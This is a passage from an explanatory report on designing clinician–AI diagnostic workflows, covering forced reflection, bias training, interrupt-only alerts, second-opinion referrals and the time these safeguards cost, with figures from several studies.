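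Doctors may respond differently from online workers, and studies of forced reflection without AI have had mixed results among doctors. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised trial in which medical professionals solved vignettes designed to mislead them. The tool used the mnemonic SLOW to prompt reflection, but *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that it made no difference to diagnostic accuracy.

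The results of a smaller study appear much more encouraging, but systematic analysis may explain only part of the improvement. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, asked nine kidney specialists and six residents for an initial diagnosis in each of ten cases, then prompted them to analyse the rest of the case systematically. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% and the residents' from 40.0% to 70.0%. Both groups received more information about the case between the two answers, which would have helped even if they had reasoned as before.

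### Training doctors to catch errors

Training takes no time during a consultation, but a doctor has to remember to use it. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) compared 145 medical students who attended a 90-minute seminar on avoiding diagnostic traps with 46 who did not. About three weeks later, the students diagnosed six computer-based cases. Some cases had a second diagnosis that a student could miss by stopping after the first. About half of each group found it (52% with the seminar, 48% without).

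This null result comes from teaching students a strategy in advance, whereas Buçinca and colleagues' software interrupted people as they made decisions. The researchers also did not assign the students at random, and the comparison group was so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to avoid specific errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children made fewer of those errors on vignettes. Training people to avoid specific errors may work better than general advice to be careful.

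Training doctors to use language models has not been enough either. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training, but planted errors still misled them. In the warning-signal trial, the signals improved scores even though both groups had AI training. A course could show doctors the omissions and false reassurance that models actually produce, but researchers would have to test whether doctors notice these errors months later and still accept good advice.

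### Interrupting only for suspected errors

Everett and colleagues point to medical programs from the early 1980s that critiqued a doctor's plan instead of proposing one. A language model can do the same in the background, as in the Kenyan clinics, where a red alert interrupted the clinician only if the model found a serious problem. The clinician forms a view without the model's help and loses no time when the model finds no problem.

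A tool that interrupts only when it finds a problem with the clinician's plan gives her fewer chances to follow wrong advice, but she may still take the lack of a warning as a sign that her plan is correct. The tool also has to process her plan to criticise it, so her mistakes can bias its output. The software could reduce this risk by having the model make a diagnosis from the findings alone, then alerting her if it differs from hers in a way that matters for treatment.

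If a tool flags every small disagreement with the clinician, clinicians will learn to dismiss it, but if it flags only cases where the model is nearly certain, it will miss many errors. Xu and colleagues suggest varying the amount of detail instead, with a short reason in routine cases and more evidence, including findings that conflict with the diagnosis, when the clinician and the AI disagree.

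Doctors sometimes have to interrupt the model to correct it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, by replaying 300 cases in stages. At 150 points where a system had made its first error, they gave it different kinds of feedback and let it continue. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while a correction that named the problem, the right action and the reason fixed 73.6%. Some systems therefore failed to fix an error even when told the right action.

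However, the explicit corrections were more often followed by a new potentially unsafe decision within the next two stages (30.2%, compared with 19.7% for the bare rejections). A doctor who spots a wrong step should therefore spell out the correction and then check the new plan as carefully as the old one.

### Sending disagreements to a second clinician

Xu and colleagues propose an automatic second human opinion whenever the AI's suggestion significantly changes a clinician's initial assessment. In the 100 vignettes, the doctor who accepted 90% of good advice and resisted half of the bad changed 23 answers, 18 for the better and 5 for the worse. A second clinician who reviewed all 23 could correct the 5 that got worse, but would not see the two cases in which the doctor rejected good advice, because those answers did not change. To catch underreliance as well, the hospital would have to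 seek a second opinion on every important disagreement between the doctor and the AI, even when the doctor kept her original answer.

Letting doctors decide when to ask a colleague for a second opinion may not work well. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who answered before seeing the program's output were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the program. Committing to an answer first may have protected them from some of the program's errors, but it may also have made them less willing to seek help with their own errors.

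The second clinician should also judge the case before seeing either answer. Two people who look at the same advice together can make the same mistake, as the pairs in Skitka's flight experiments did. Suppose an independent colleague picks the right answer in 80% of the disagreements where either the doctor or the model is right. With the older model, the final score would be 89, higher than the doctor's or the model's alone. With the better model, it would be 92, below the model's own 95, because the colleague would reject some of its correct answers.

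A referral cannot help when the doctor and the model agree on a wrong diagnosis. For some disagreements, a test is more useful than another opinion. If the emergency doctor suspected an aneurysm and the model favoured a kidney stone, a bedside ultrasound would show whether there was an aneurysm faster than a colleague could read the notes.

### The cost in time

In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors spent an average of 631 seconds on each case when they used the AI first and 688 seconds when they answered before using it. The 57-second difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, all from the group that answered first. Over a shift of 20 patients, an extra 57 seconds per patient would add 19 minutes, and an extra 92 seconds would add about half an hour. In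 Fogliato and colleagues' study, both groups took about 190 seconds per X-ray, so answering first does not always take longer.

Second opinions would take more time. Only one of the two, doctor or model, is right in 30 of the 100 vignettes with the older model and in 24 with the better one. If the hospital referred these cases to a colleague at five minutes each, the colleague would spend two to two and a half hours on every 100 patients, and more if the hospital also referred cases where the doctor and the model gave different wrong diagnoses.

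Warning signals can save time if they let doctors skip some checks. In the example with 1,000 cases, the signal that flagged 80% of errors produced 135 warnings. At three minutes each, checking the flagged answers would take just under seven hours, while checking every answer would take 50. But a doctor who checked only the flagged answers would receive ten wrong answers without a warning.
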